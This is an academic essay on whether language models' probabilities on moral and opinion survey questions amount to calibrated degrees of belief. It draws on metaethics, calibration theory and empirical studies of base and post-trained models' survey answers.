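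Ridge's newer reply is that expressivists can understand credence as philosophers commonly do, in terms of the bets a person would accept. On this view, credence is not part of the internal structure of a judgment. Few people would know how to respond to an offer to bet on utilitarianism, but some choices are bets on moral claims. Suppose a woman believes that she will be punished after death for lying if lying is wrong. Telling a lie is then a bet that lying isn't wrong. If the lie would gain her one unit of something she values, and being punished would leave her nine units worse off overall, she should lie only if her credence that lying is wrong is below 0.1. For people without such beliefs, Ridge considers how they would choose if they thought that something they cared about depended on the moral claim.

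This seems the most promising reply, because it lets expressivists and realists compare moral and factual credences on one scale. But it depends on expressivists solving some of their other problems, such as explaining what "lying is wrong" means inside an "if" clause. Sepielli (2012) argues in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* that some forms of expressivism can meet Smith's challenge, while Bykvist and Olson reply that Sepielli's account shares many of the earlier theories' problems.

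Even if Ridge is right, calibration requires that bets be settled, and a bet can reveal a credence without ever being settled. Ridge mentions that the philosopher James Dreier thinks neither realists nor expressivists can explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. In the example above, the woman's beliefs about the afterlife are enough to give her a credence, but no one else can tell from them whether she won.

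Many expressivists speak of moral truth. On their usual account, saying it is true that eating meat is wrong is the same as saying that eating meat is wrong. They can therefore accept that someone gave a credence of 0.9 to a hundred moral claims of which only 60 were true. But to count those 60, they have to take a moral position on each claim. A charge of miscalibration is then partly a moral criticism, and a researcher can't establish it while staying neutral on the questions. Realists face much the same problem in practice. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that some realists can adopt the expressivists' moves, which would leave no important difference between the two views.

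### Disagreement without a mistake

On some subjects, it seems that two people can disagree without either being wrong. Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives the example of Olivia, who believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity, who believes the opposite. Both know the two artists' work and have thought about it carefully. Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake.

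There is a short argument that Felicity and Olivia can't disagree about Matisse without one of them being mistaken. Believing something untrue is a mistake. If Matisse is better, Felicity has made that mistake, and if he isn't, Olivia has.

The same reasoning applies to calibration. Suppose Olivia and Felicity compare a hundred pairs of artists. Olivia is 90% confident in each of her answers, and Felicity is 90% confident in the opposite answer each time. If each question has one true answer, their correct answers must add up to 100. They can't both be right 90 times, so they can't both be calibrated.

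A realist can accept this and still say that neither woman reasoned badly. Kölbel doubts that this is enough, because it is puzzling how someone who is fully informed and makes no error of method could still form a false belief. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* is more sympathetic. It argues that realism can allow for faultless moral disagreement if it is "understood epistemically", in terms of how people form their beliefs. On this approach, a person's moral confidence could be both reasonable and miscalibrated.

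Another response is that "Matisse is better" only means "I prefer Matisse". Olivia and Felicity can then both be right nearly all the time, since each is an authority on her own preferences, but they no longer disagree. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between the two statements. Suppose he believes on Monday that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday he has looked at more paintings and thinks his belief that Matisse is better was false, but it is still true that he preferred Matisse on Monday.

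Kölbel's own solution makes truth relative. The same claim can be true from one person's perspective and untrue from another's, and a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective. Olivia can then be right 90 times out of 100 from her perspective and Felicity 90 times out of 100 from hers, so both are calibrated.

The philosopher John MacFarlane defends a different relativism, in which a claim's truth depends partly on the situation of the person assessing it. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, asks what practical difference such a notion of truth would make. MacFarlane's answer is that it changes when people must take back what they said. Suppose a man said "rhubarb is delicious" as a child but now hates it. If the claim was about his tastes at the time, he has nothing to take back, but if its truth depends on the tastes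 of whoever assesses it, he must now withdraw it.

A calibration score based on MacFarlane's kind of truth would depend on the scorer. The man's confident childhood answer would count as correct when he gave it and as incorrect now, although the answer and the confidence are the same. Both kinds of relativism are also contested. According to Wright, most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent.

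If relativism is right, anyone who claims that a language model is miscalibrated about matters of taste has to specify a perspective. Kölbel suggests that a person's own responses help determine which perspective is theirs, so it might be a mistake to believe that anchovies are tasty if they disgust you. A language model has never eaten an anchovy, so its perspective can't be determined this way. A researcher can supply one by asking the model to answer for a particular person or culture. This still differs from the population standard, because people can misapply their own standards, so most of them may say something that those standards don't support.

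### What is calibration worth where there is a truth?

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about how much calibration matters, even on subjects with undisputed truths. van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, makes an ambitious case for it. Whether a decision to go to the theatre was reasonable depends on what you knew beforehand, such as the reviews and the price, but whether events vindicated it depends on how good the performance was. van Fraassen argues that we can judge probabilities in both ways too, and that for them vindication is calibration.

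Van Fraassen then uses vindication to explain what makes probabilities reasonable. He counts a set of probabilities as unreasonable if it could not possibly turn out to be calibrated, and he proves that a set avoids this exactly when it obeys the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it will rain all day, a 30% chance that it will be dry all day, and a 60% chance that one or the other will happen. The last figure should be 50%, because the share of days that are either rainy or dry throughout is always the sum of the two separate shares. She therefore can't be calibrated over any collection of similar days, and her three figures must miss the true frequencies by at least ten points in total.

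Pooling forecasts can hide errors, as it can with opinion items. Van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who says every day for a hundred days that the chance of rain is 30%, the chance of rain or snow is 50%, and the chance of rain, snow or hail is 30%. The last figure is absurd, because adding hail can't make the event less likely. But suppose it never rains, there is rain or snow on 50 days, and there is rain, snow or hail on 60. Of the 200 forecasts of 30%, 60 come true, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Van Fraassen therefore requires calibration for each type of event separately.

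Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and learns each day whether the previous day's forecast came true, must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. Suppose she names a temperature each day that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. She has to treat this as a fluke, however long it continues. If she corrects her forecasts because of her record, she violates the principles that made her coherent.

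Dawid treats this as a difficulty for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster has such faith in their own calibration. The theorem also assumes regular feedback. Nobody regularly learns whether their moral judgments were true, so the theorem gives a coherent person no reason to expect their moral credences to be calibrated.

Dawid also discusses a closer parallel, earlier work on one-off estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Someone who suspects they are a poor estimator shouldn't treat their errors on these questions as independent, because the same person made all the estimates. Likewise, a person who comes to think they wrongly ignored one group's interests has some reason to be less sure of their moral judgments about other groups.

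Scoring forecasters on calibration over a short run can also give them a bad incentive, because quoting a familiar overall rate may be safer than using everything they know about the case.

*The calibration question* (1984) is more dismissive, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. It offers a different definition of calibration, under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. This seems too permissive for weather forecasts. If it stays dry on four out of every ten days for which a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, the public has good reason to trust her less, even if her probabilities are coherent. There is no such track record for moral credences, so coherence may be the only part of calibration that anyone can check.

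### What can still be wrong with an opinion?

An expressivist or a relativist can still criticise a set of credences for being incoherent. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.8 to "eating any kind of meat is wrong" and 0.6 to "eating beef is wrong". The first claim implies the second, so the second credence must be at least 0.8 to be coherent with the first, whether or not either claim is true.

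It is less clear why incoherence would be a fault if there were no moral truth. Van Fraassen's argument assumes that credences can be vindicated. Another well-known argument is that incoherent people will accept a set of bets on which they are sure to lose, but that assumes someone can settle the bets. Ridge describes a view that avoids both assumptions, on which a person's credences are the numbers that make the best sense of their choices if their preferences are taken to be consistent. Coherence is then part of what it is to have credences. But coherence rules out very little, since a person with appalling values can be perfectly coherent.

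Opinions can also be more or less responsive to reasons. Kölbel thinks that some, but not all, disagreements about taste are faultless. In another of his examples, Bob believes that the actress Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling. If he believes this only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he has made a mistake that a photograph could correct. Lenman's improved self allows a similar criticism, because a judgment is open to criticism if better information would change it.

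Responsiveness implies that someone's confidence that eating meat is wrong should be open to change if they learn how farmers treat animals, and that it shouldn't change because a survey lists "no" before "yes". But responsiveness can't show whether the right level of confidence is 60% or 97%.

### Which survey questions does this affect?

The dispute about moral truth doesn't affect all opinion survey questions equally. Some ask people about themselves, such as how satisfied they are with their lives, and these have true answers even if no moral claim is true. When a model predicts a particular person's answer, a researcher can check the prediction against what the person says. When the model answers for itself, it may have no satisfaction to report, but that doesn't depend on whether moral claims can be true.

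"Which artist do you prefer?" is a question of this kind, while "Which artist is better?" asks for a value judgment. Surveys can easily switch from one to the other, and respondents may not notice. If "better" only means "preferred by me", the two questions don't differ, but Kölbel's example of changing his mind about Matisse is a good reason to distinguish them.

Policy questions usually combine facts and values. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a utilitarian, someone who believes that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Her confidence that a vegetarian diet is right depends on how sure she is that it increases happiness and how sure she is that happiness is what matters. Suppose her credences in these two claims are 0.9 and 0.6, she treats them as independent, and she sees no other reason to be vegetarian. Her credence that the diet is right is then 0.54.

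Evidence about farming and health could show that 0.9 was too high, but it couldn't show that 0.6 was, because that credence concerns a pure question of value. If a survey asks only whether people should be vegetarian, we can't tell from a person's single answer how much of their doubt is about the facts. The factual part can be well or badly calibrated on any of these views. Whether the value part can be depends on which view of moral truth is right, and even a realist has no neutral way to score it.

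## What does a base model's spread of answers represent?

When a base model gives "yes" a probability of 40% on the meat question, the 40% may be a forecast of what the writer of this particular document would say, rather than a degree of confidence that eating meat is wrong. The model's developers trained it to predict text by many people with different opinions, and the identity of this document's writer is uncertain. This author uncertainty concerns an ordinary fact about a document, so it makes sense whether or not moral claims can be true.

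### Predicting an unknown author

Suppose that two types of author write the documents in which the meat question appears, in equal numbers. Animal campaigners answer "yes" with probability 0.7, and cookery writers do so with probability 0.1. If nothing in the text hints at the type, the best prediction is an average over both:

P(yes given text) = sum over author types of P(type given text) × P(yes given type)

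= 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

The base model's figure for "yes" in the meat example is 40%, but no author in this imaginary world, whether campaigner or cookery writer, has a 40% chance of saying "yes".

The weights on the two types depend on the text before the question. If that text is a recipe for beef stew, the weights might favour cookery writers nine to one. The probability of "yes" then falls to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16. The model and the authors' opinions haven't changed, but the model now has better evidence about who is writing. A base model therefore has many answer distributions for the same opinion item, one for each text that could come before it.

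More information about the author also improves the forecast. Giving everyone a 40% probability produces an expected Brier score of 0.24, while giving campaigners 70% and cookery writers 10% lowers it to 0.15. The remaining 0.15 comes from variation within each type.

The formula assumes that once we know the type, the answer doesn't depend on the rest of the text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version that drops this assumption and replaces the few types with a continuous range of author states, which include emotions, beliefs and goals.

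Kang and colleagues use this picture to explain why a simulated person can seem inconsistent. A short description, such as "a nurse in her forties", fits a huge number of people. A researcher who runs a base model twice from that description may get a regular churchgoer the first time and an atheist the second. Kang and colleagues argue that each run has picked out a different part of the group that fits the description, so the difference isn't an error. A long first-person life story fits fewer people, but may still fit more than one. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) therefore describes a simulated person's traits with probabilities unless the story states them outright.

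### Divided authors or torn ones?

A 40/60 spread could also come from a population in which every author says "yes" with probability 0.4. A single question can't distinguish this population from a mixture of campaigners and cookery writers. A second question in the same document can distinguish them if it rephrases the first and each author's answers are independent given the author's type.

In the mixture, campaigners who say "yes" account for 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of all documents, and cookery writers who say "yes" account for 0.05. After a "yes", the chance that the author is a campaigner is 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 87.5%, and the chance of a second "yes" is 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 62.5%. If all the authors are equally torn, a first "yes" is no evidence of who is writing, so the chance of a second "yes" stays at 40%.

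| Probability of "yes" | Campaigners and cookery writers | Everyone equally torn |
|---|---|---|
| To the first question | 40% | 40% |
| To the reworded question, after "yes" | 62.5% | 40% |
| To the reworded question, after "no" | 25% | 40% |

A rise after the first "yes" isn't conclusive, because the model may be copying earlier text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 continued a sentence about grilled cheese by repeating it word for word. A researcher can check for copying by reversing the second question and asking whether eating meat is acceptable. If authors treat "acceptable" as the opposite of "wrong", the mixture implies that a "yes" to the first question lowers the chance of a "yes" to the second from 60% to 37.5%, whereas copying would raise it.

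The reversal doesn't control for people's desire to seem consistent. Someone who is torn may say "yes" and then stick to it to avoid looking foolish, which would produce the same pattern as a mixture of types. The test therefore shows only whether a document's answers are as consistent as one person's would be, not whether that person had a settled opinion beforehand.

Nobody can calculate a figure like the 62.5% for a real model either, because the types and their weights are unknown. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for models trained on ordinary text, whose starting distribution over personas is unknown. Researchers can check whether an earlier answer moves the later one in the right direction, but they have no exact figure to compare the result with.

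### Models trained on several kinds of author

Andreas tested the idea in an artificial world where the types of author are known. An encyclopedia describes this world in simple statements such as "cats are mammals". A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without telling it who wrote each one.

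The trained network then generated its own articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an author who believes only the first set, 33% with one who believes only the second, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. The articles contradicted each other, but most kept to one coherent set of beliefs. The proportions were close to the one-third shares in the training data.

The network's internal state contained information about the author. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the state at the fifth token of an article. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state over articles by believers in the first set. After this change, the network produced statements of their type 89% of the time, so the information about the author affected what it wrote.

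Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect a model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, a belief about any proposition. The beliefs belong to the particular authors it imitates. In the meat example, the campaigner and the cookery writer each have an opinion, but the 40% needn't be anyone's opinion. This leaves open whether the 40% could still count as a credence.

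The encyclopedia is far simpler than real text, and Andreas accepts that real models infer a text's author less cleanly, since they can contradict themselves within a document. Product reviews are a more realistic case, and they express opinions. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

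A base model can use an author's views on one subject to help predict their views on another only if its training text contains groups of authors who share both. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented authors who wrote equations. Each mathematical symbol had a correct meaning and a wrong one. In some training sets, certain authors were reliable about every symbol and others about none. In other sets, each author was reliable about different symbols. A model could extend a new author's reliability to symbols it had never seen that author use only if its training set had a generally reliable group. By the same reasoning, an author's opinion about meat should help a base model predict their opinion about leather only if the two went together in its training text.

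### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, extend this account to post-trained assistants. They use "persona" for any character a model can simulate, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. According to the paper, training on text gives a model a distribution over personas, and post-training then gives more weight to those that would have produced the example replies. The result is still a distribution, so an assistant can behave as somewhat different characters in different conversations.

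The writer of a text and the person speaking in it may be different, which complicates a base model's uncertainty about the author. For example, a novelist who eats meat may create a character who thinks eating meat is wrong. The model has to predict the character's answer, and the writer's own opinion may be little help. A "yes" in the training text therefore isn't always something a real person believed.

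Like Andreas, Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to discuss the beliefs and values of a character in a model-generated story, but consider it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to the model itself. They don't claim that personas explain everything an assistant does, and they consider how much personas do explain to be an important open question.

Most of their evidence concerns assistants, so it supports the account of base models only indirectly. In these assistants, a pattern of internal activity distinguishes the assistant from other characters. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training apparently didn't have to create the assistant from nothing, which is what we would expect if base models already represent many kinds of speaker.

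### What is a base model calibrated to?

A base model forecasts an event, namely what an unknown author writes next. It is calibrated in this sense if, among all the places where it gives "yes" a probability of 40%, the text continues with "yes" 40% of the time. Anyone who has the text can check this, even for an opinion question, without deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

In principle, a model can be calibrated about the meaning of a continuation as well as about the next token. This matters because an author can express one opinion in many ways, so calibration about the next token alone could be shallow. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration using any rule that sorts possible continuations into groups. They add up the model's probabilities within each group and compare the totals with the group that the real continuation falls into. One such rule groups trivia answers by meaning.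 For the meat question, a rule could group "yes", "of course it is" and "I went vegan for a reason" together.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated under such a rule exactly when it couldn't predict better by systematically raising or lowering its top group's probability at any level of confidence. The proof requires only that each text continues in one of the groups, not that any group is the correct answer, so it applies to opinions as well as facts.

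To test whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. One-word answers to yes-or-no questions should be easy to predict, so there is reason to expect calibration on simple opinion questions. But the experiments covered only trivia and mathematics, so this remains a prediction.

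Evidence from conversation is somewhat closer to opinions. If a base model's distribution matches people's, the model should give real replies about the same probability, on average, as replies it generates. Kang and colleagues compared these probabilities for seven pairs of base and post-trained models on five collections of dialogue, including Reddit discussions and conversations with chatbots. The base models gave both kinds of reply nearly equal probabilities, while the post-trained models gave their own replies much higher probabilities than they gave people's. This is a fairly weak test, however, because a model could give real replies the right probability on average while giving too much to some opinions and too little to others.

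Even perfect calibration of this kind means only that the model's probabilities match how often answers appear in a body of text. Text that poses a trivia question usually continues with the correct answer, so predicting the text is nearly the same as being right. For an opinion question, the model's probabilities can only be checked against what people wrote.

Writers don't represent the population either. In the meat example, 30% of people say "yes". If those people write roughly 56% more per person on the subject than everyone else, "yes" makes up 40% of the answers in the text. The base model's 40% is then ten points too high for the population but exactly right for the text, which is what the model was trained to predict.

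### When the letters matter more than the answers

All of this assumes that the probabilities reflect what the answers mean, but part of a base model's spread may come from how researchers ask the question. Survey items with lettered options don't look much like ordinary prose, and a model may respond to the letters or their order instead of the meaning of the answers.

Suppose the meat question lists "no" as option A and "yes" as option B, and the base model gives B a probability of 40%. The researcher then swaps the options. If "yes" still gets 40%, the model is responding to the answers. If B still gets 40%, the model is responding only to the option's letter or position, so "yes" now gets 60% and the average over the two orders is exactly 50/50.

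*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, both base and post-trained, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions concern facts such as sex, income and health insurance. The researchers read the next-token probabilities for the lettered options, first with the options in the survey's order and then in every possible order. For questions with many options, they used a large sample of orders instead.

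With the answer options in their original order, how evenly a model spread its answers depended far more on the model than on the question. Americans split almost equally when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but a given base model spread its answers about equally widely on both questions. All the models also favoured whichever option was labelled A, and smaller models did so very strongly.

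After the researchers averaged over the different orders of the answer options, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. The differences the models had shown before were therefore mostly due to the options' letters and positions. The averaged answers were, on average, closer to uniform than to the census results for the country or any state.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favored the label A because "A" often begins an English sentence. When they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, small models preferred I. When they used letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions grew. Training on text should produce a preference for common first words, so this preference is a sensible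 prediction about English but not evidence about opinions.

These questions were about people's circumstances rather than their views, and the models are now old. But the same researchers got very similar results when they repeated the analysis on opinion questions, using around 1,500 from Pew surveys of Americans and around 2,300 from international surveys. All the models they tested this way were closer to uniform answers than to the answers of any demographic group or country.

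If a model's answers are nearly uniform, it will look most similar to whichever group is most evenly divided, which undermines a common way of deciding whose opinions a model shares. In the Pew surveys, the groups with the most even answers included people on low incomes and political moderates. Earlier research had found that base models were most aligned with these groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that the evenness of the groups' answers at least partly explains this finding, so it need not mean that such people wrote more of the training text.

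Rescaling can create an artificial spread too. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 2%, "no" 3%, and everything else 95%, perhaps because it predicts that another question will follow. A researcher who looks only at "yes" and "no" will report a 40/60 split based on 5% of the model's probability. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) show a real example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, asked a political question with no other context, predicted something other than "yes" or "no".

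### Could uniform answers still be a good forecast?

A defender of author uncertainty can reply that a uniform distribution may be a good prediction of the text. A question with lettered options and the word "Answer:" looks like part of an exam, and a model that can't predict which option the answer key gives should assign each letter about the same probability. The model would then be uncertain about the document's contents, as the account implies, and might even be well calibrated. But its spread of answers would represent uncertainty about an answer key, so comparing it with a population's opinions would be a mistake.

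Sensitivity to wording is also a weaker objection than it may seem, because wording affects people's answers too. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed Pew questions in ways that are known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the options, and in ways that aren't, such as adding typing errors. But none of the nine models they tested consistently reacted as people do. Even the most human-like, the base version of Llama 2 70B, changed its answers significantly on some sets of questions when they contained scrambled or misspelt words.

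A misspelling is irrelevant to a person filling in a survey, but it is evidence for a system that predicts unknown authors, because a badly spelled questionnaire probably comes from a different sort of document than a carefully edited one. Some of the shifts that Tjuatja and colleagues found could therefore be reasonable inferences about the author. A preference for the letter A is much harder to defend this way, because the order of the options is very weak evidence about the person answering.

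A stronger test is whether a model's answers to a whole questionnaire could have come from one person. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models complete the census questions in sequence, with a summary of the previous answers in the prompt. They generated 500 sets of answers from GPT-4 and 100,000 from each of the other models. A classifier could tell these sets from real ones with more than 90% accuracy. On the 2016 American National Election Studies, which includes political questions, accuracy was at least 99%.

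That result counts against the idea that a base model picks an author and then answers as that author would. It doesn't refute the idea, because the classifier may have relied on answers that were too common or too rare overall, and each simulated person could still have been coherent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a real person's answers to all but one question in an election survey. GPT-3 predicted the missing answer with fairly good calibration on some questions. Real answers may provide evidence about the author that a blank questionnaire lacks.

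### Newer tests on opinion items

The order of the options still affects models' answers in some recent studies. When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scales in their World Values Survey experiment, the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used a small post-trained model, so neither post-training nor using a newer model is enough to remove the effect.

The order of the answer options may no longer be the main source of error in the most capable models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-6-sol, a post-trained model, answered policy questions as a large set of invented people. On seven items, its results differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points with the options in their original order and 33 with the options shuffled. Shuffling made little difference, so most of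 the error must have another source. On a housing question, 98.8% of the simulated people put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of real respondents.

Recent evidence on base models is scarcer. In *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), the best base model scored 15.9 on a scale where 0 is no better than a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect match, so newer base models can beat a uniform guess, but only slightly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, found something similar for models they hadn't yet trained on surveys, although their figures don't isolate the effect of being a base model. On Pew items with a demographic group specified in the prompt, Llama-3-70B's average distance from the group's answers was 0.138, compared with 0.178 for uniform answers and about 0.031 for a fresh sample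 of people from the same group. The result also depended heavily on how the prompt described the group. When the prompt told the model to answer as if it were a member, the distance rose to 0.209, which is worse than uniform.

Haller and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the test with two questions. They took the answers that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had given to a voting-advice questionnaire. For each politician, they put 60 answers on political issues into the prompt and asked the model to predict the politician's answer to a further question about values. If a base model infers the author from the text, it should be able to infer the politician's outlook from 60 answers with little uncertainty, and its probabilities should differ greatly between politicians.

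The probability that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave to "yes" varied surprisingly little across the questions and politicians, averaging 55% with a standard deviation of 9 points. The answer it rated more likely was right 54.5% of the time, whereas always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 61.6% of the time. The politicians' earlier answers contained enough information to do better, because the post-trained version of the same model was right 83.9% of the time.

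The base model's accuracy varied widely by topic. It correctly predicted the answers of 82% of politicians on redistribution and 77% on the environment, so it did use the earlier answers. But it was correct for only 24% on criminality and 27% on state security. The politicians were almost evenly divided on both of these topics, so a model that ignored the context and gave everyone the same answer would have been right about half the time. The context must have pushed the base model's predictions in the wrong direction. The model may have been repeating the more common word in the earlier answers. If politicians on one side said "yes" more often to the 60 earlier questions, this would work well on statements that this side supports and badly on those it opposes.

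Haller and colleagues wrote the prompts as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that suits post-trained models. Base models may infer authors better from text that resembles what people write, so some experiments replace the questionnaire with a life story. *Synthia* (2025) gave models backstories grounded in social media posts and then asked them Pew questions. It used models without instruction tuning because Moon and colleagues had found that such models simulated survey answers better than instruction-tuned ones.

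Author uncertainty therefore seems a good account of what training on text pushes a base model towards, but a poor guide to what any particular survey result means. For the base model in the meat example, we would want to check whether "yes" stays at 40% when we swap the options, whether a beef stew recipe in the prompt lowers it, and whether an earlier answer moves it in the right direction even when the wording is reversed. If the 40% fails these checks, it isn't a forecast of anyone's opinion, though it may still be an accurate forecast of the next token.

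## Is the chance of giving an answer a degree of belief in it?

A base model's 40% for "yes" may only forecast what an unknown author would write, but a post-trained assistant seems to give its own answer. Still, the chance of giving an answer can differ widely from the degree of belief in it, even in a sensible person, so answering "no" to the meat question 97% of the time doesn't show that the assistant is 97% sure that eating meat isn't wrong.

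### Three numbers for one answer

Suppose the researchers also ask the post-trained model how confident it is that eating meat isn't wrong, and what share of the people in the survey would answer "no". With its two replies, which are invented for this example, they have three numbers.

| What the number describes | Post-trained model | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model answers "no" | 97% | Nothing, unless someone uses it as a forecast |
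| The model's confidence that "no" is right | 65% | The moral truth, if there is one |
| The share of people it expects to answer "no" | 72% | The survey, in which 70% did |

A person's degree of belief in an answer can consistently differ from both her chance of giving it and the share of other people she expects to give it. Suppose a woman is 65% sure that eating meat isn't wrong. If she is asked whether it's wrong and has to answer yes or no, she can sensibly say "no" every time, because she thinks that answer is more likely to be right. She can also expect 72% of other people to say "no". A committed vegan might be nearly certain that eating meat is wrong and equally certain that most people disagree.

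Some surveys ask people both what they think and what they expect others to think. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 thought that other people would agree, so at least two rejected the statement while expecting others to accept it. The study also samples a language model's answer repeatedly and treats each reply as coming from a different simulated person. It therefore interprets the model's probability of saying "yes" as the share of a simulated population that agrees, although other researchers would call the same number the model's confidence.

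A model can also forecast its own answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) prompts a model to estimate in how many of 100 similar situations it would take a certain action. If the post-trained model predicted that it would answer "no" to the meat question about 97 times in 100, it would be right regardless of the truth about meat. Such forecasts can be calibrated in the ordinary sense, but they are about the model's behaviour rather than ethics.

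### Confidence or human variation?

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers who build classifiers also use one set of probabilities for two purposes. Some treat the probabilities as the model's confidence that its prediction is correct, which the usual calibration formula tests. Others treat them as a description of how people's answers vary, and compare them with those answers item by item, as the population standard does.

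Common explanations of calibration can be read in two ways. According to one that Baan and colleagues quote, events to which a model assigns a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be that the model's prediction is right, or that a person chooses a particular label.

The ambiguity matters most when a model gives every answer the same probability. This could mean that all the answers are plausible or that the prediction is unreliable. For example, a model might forecast a 50/50 split on a pension reform in one country because it has learned that people there are evenly divided, and the same split in another country because it has learned nothing about opinion there. Someone planning a survey would want to know which is the case, but couldn't tell from the 50% forecast.

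Baan and colleagues want systems to represent both kinds of uncertainty, but separately. The model's distribution over answers would represent human variation, because standard training fits a classifier to people's labels and does not reward it for representing doubt about its own correctness. A separate tool, such as a second model that predicts where the first will fail, could represent that doubt. On opinion questions, the system would then report how people's answers split, with a margin of error. This would be useful to anyone studying public opinion, but it would leave out the model's confidence in the opinion itself.

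### Guessing a coin toss and describing the coin

Wagner and Abend explain why a model's chance of giving an answer can differ from its confidence even when nothing has gone wrong. Their example is a coin that is more likely to land heads than tails. If it lands heads 60% of the time, a model could have three different tasks:

- Estimating a distribution means matching the source of the data. A model that continues stories about coin tosses should write "heads" as often as the authors of such stories do, which may not be 60% of the time.
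- Predicting a response means giving the single answer that is most likely to be right.
- Reporting probabilities means stating that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction.

If a coin is more likely to land heads than tails, the best guesser says "heads" every time, even though the coin is not certain to land heads. Anyone who mistook that 100% rate for the guesser's confidence in heads would think the guesser badly overconfident. Wagner and Abend believe that many reports of overconfidence in post-trained models make this mistake.

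Wagner and Abend find the same confusion in research on grammar. If a model continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", it should write "are" about as often as people do. If asked for the most likely next word, it should answer "are" nearly every time, provided that is the most common continuation. Some researchers have treated the difference between these probabilities as a flaw in the model, but Wagner and Abend argue that the two tasks call for different distributions.

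On this account, the base model's 60% for "no" comes from estimating a distribution, and the post-trained model's 97% comes from choosing a response. A model that leaned only slightly towards "no" might say it almost every time. But the coin argument assumes that one guess is more likely to be correct than the other. If the meat question has no correct answer, accuracy can't be the reason to keep saying "no". The model might instead say "no" because that answer earned a higher reward in post-training, in which case the 97% needn't reflect any view about meat.

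Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to report probabilities explicitly. It is obvious what the probability refers to in the coin example, but for the meat question the researcher has to choose between asking how likely it is that eating meat is wrong and asking what share of people think so. Wagner and Abend accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they attribute this to a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability that better training can fix. That is a good defence of reported splits of opinion, since models can be trained on surveys and checked against them. It is a much weaker defence of a moral credence, because no dataset shows what the right number would have been.

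### Do language models have credences?

The 65% in the table is an invented reply, and a real model might have no degree of belief behind such a number. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute degrees of belief to models generally mean it literally, that models plausibly have them, though this is unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

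Their evidence for the first claim is that many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty. Some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which wouldn't worry them if they wanted only useful numbers.

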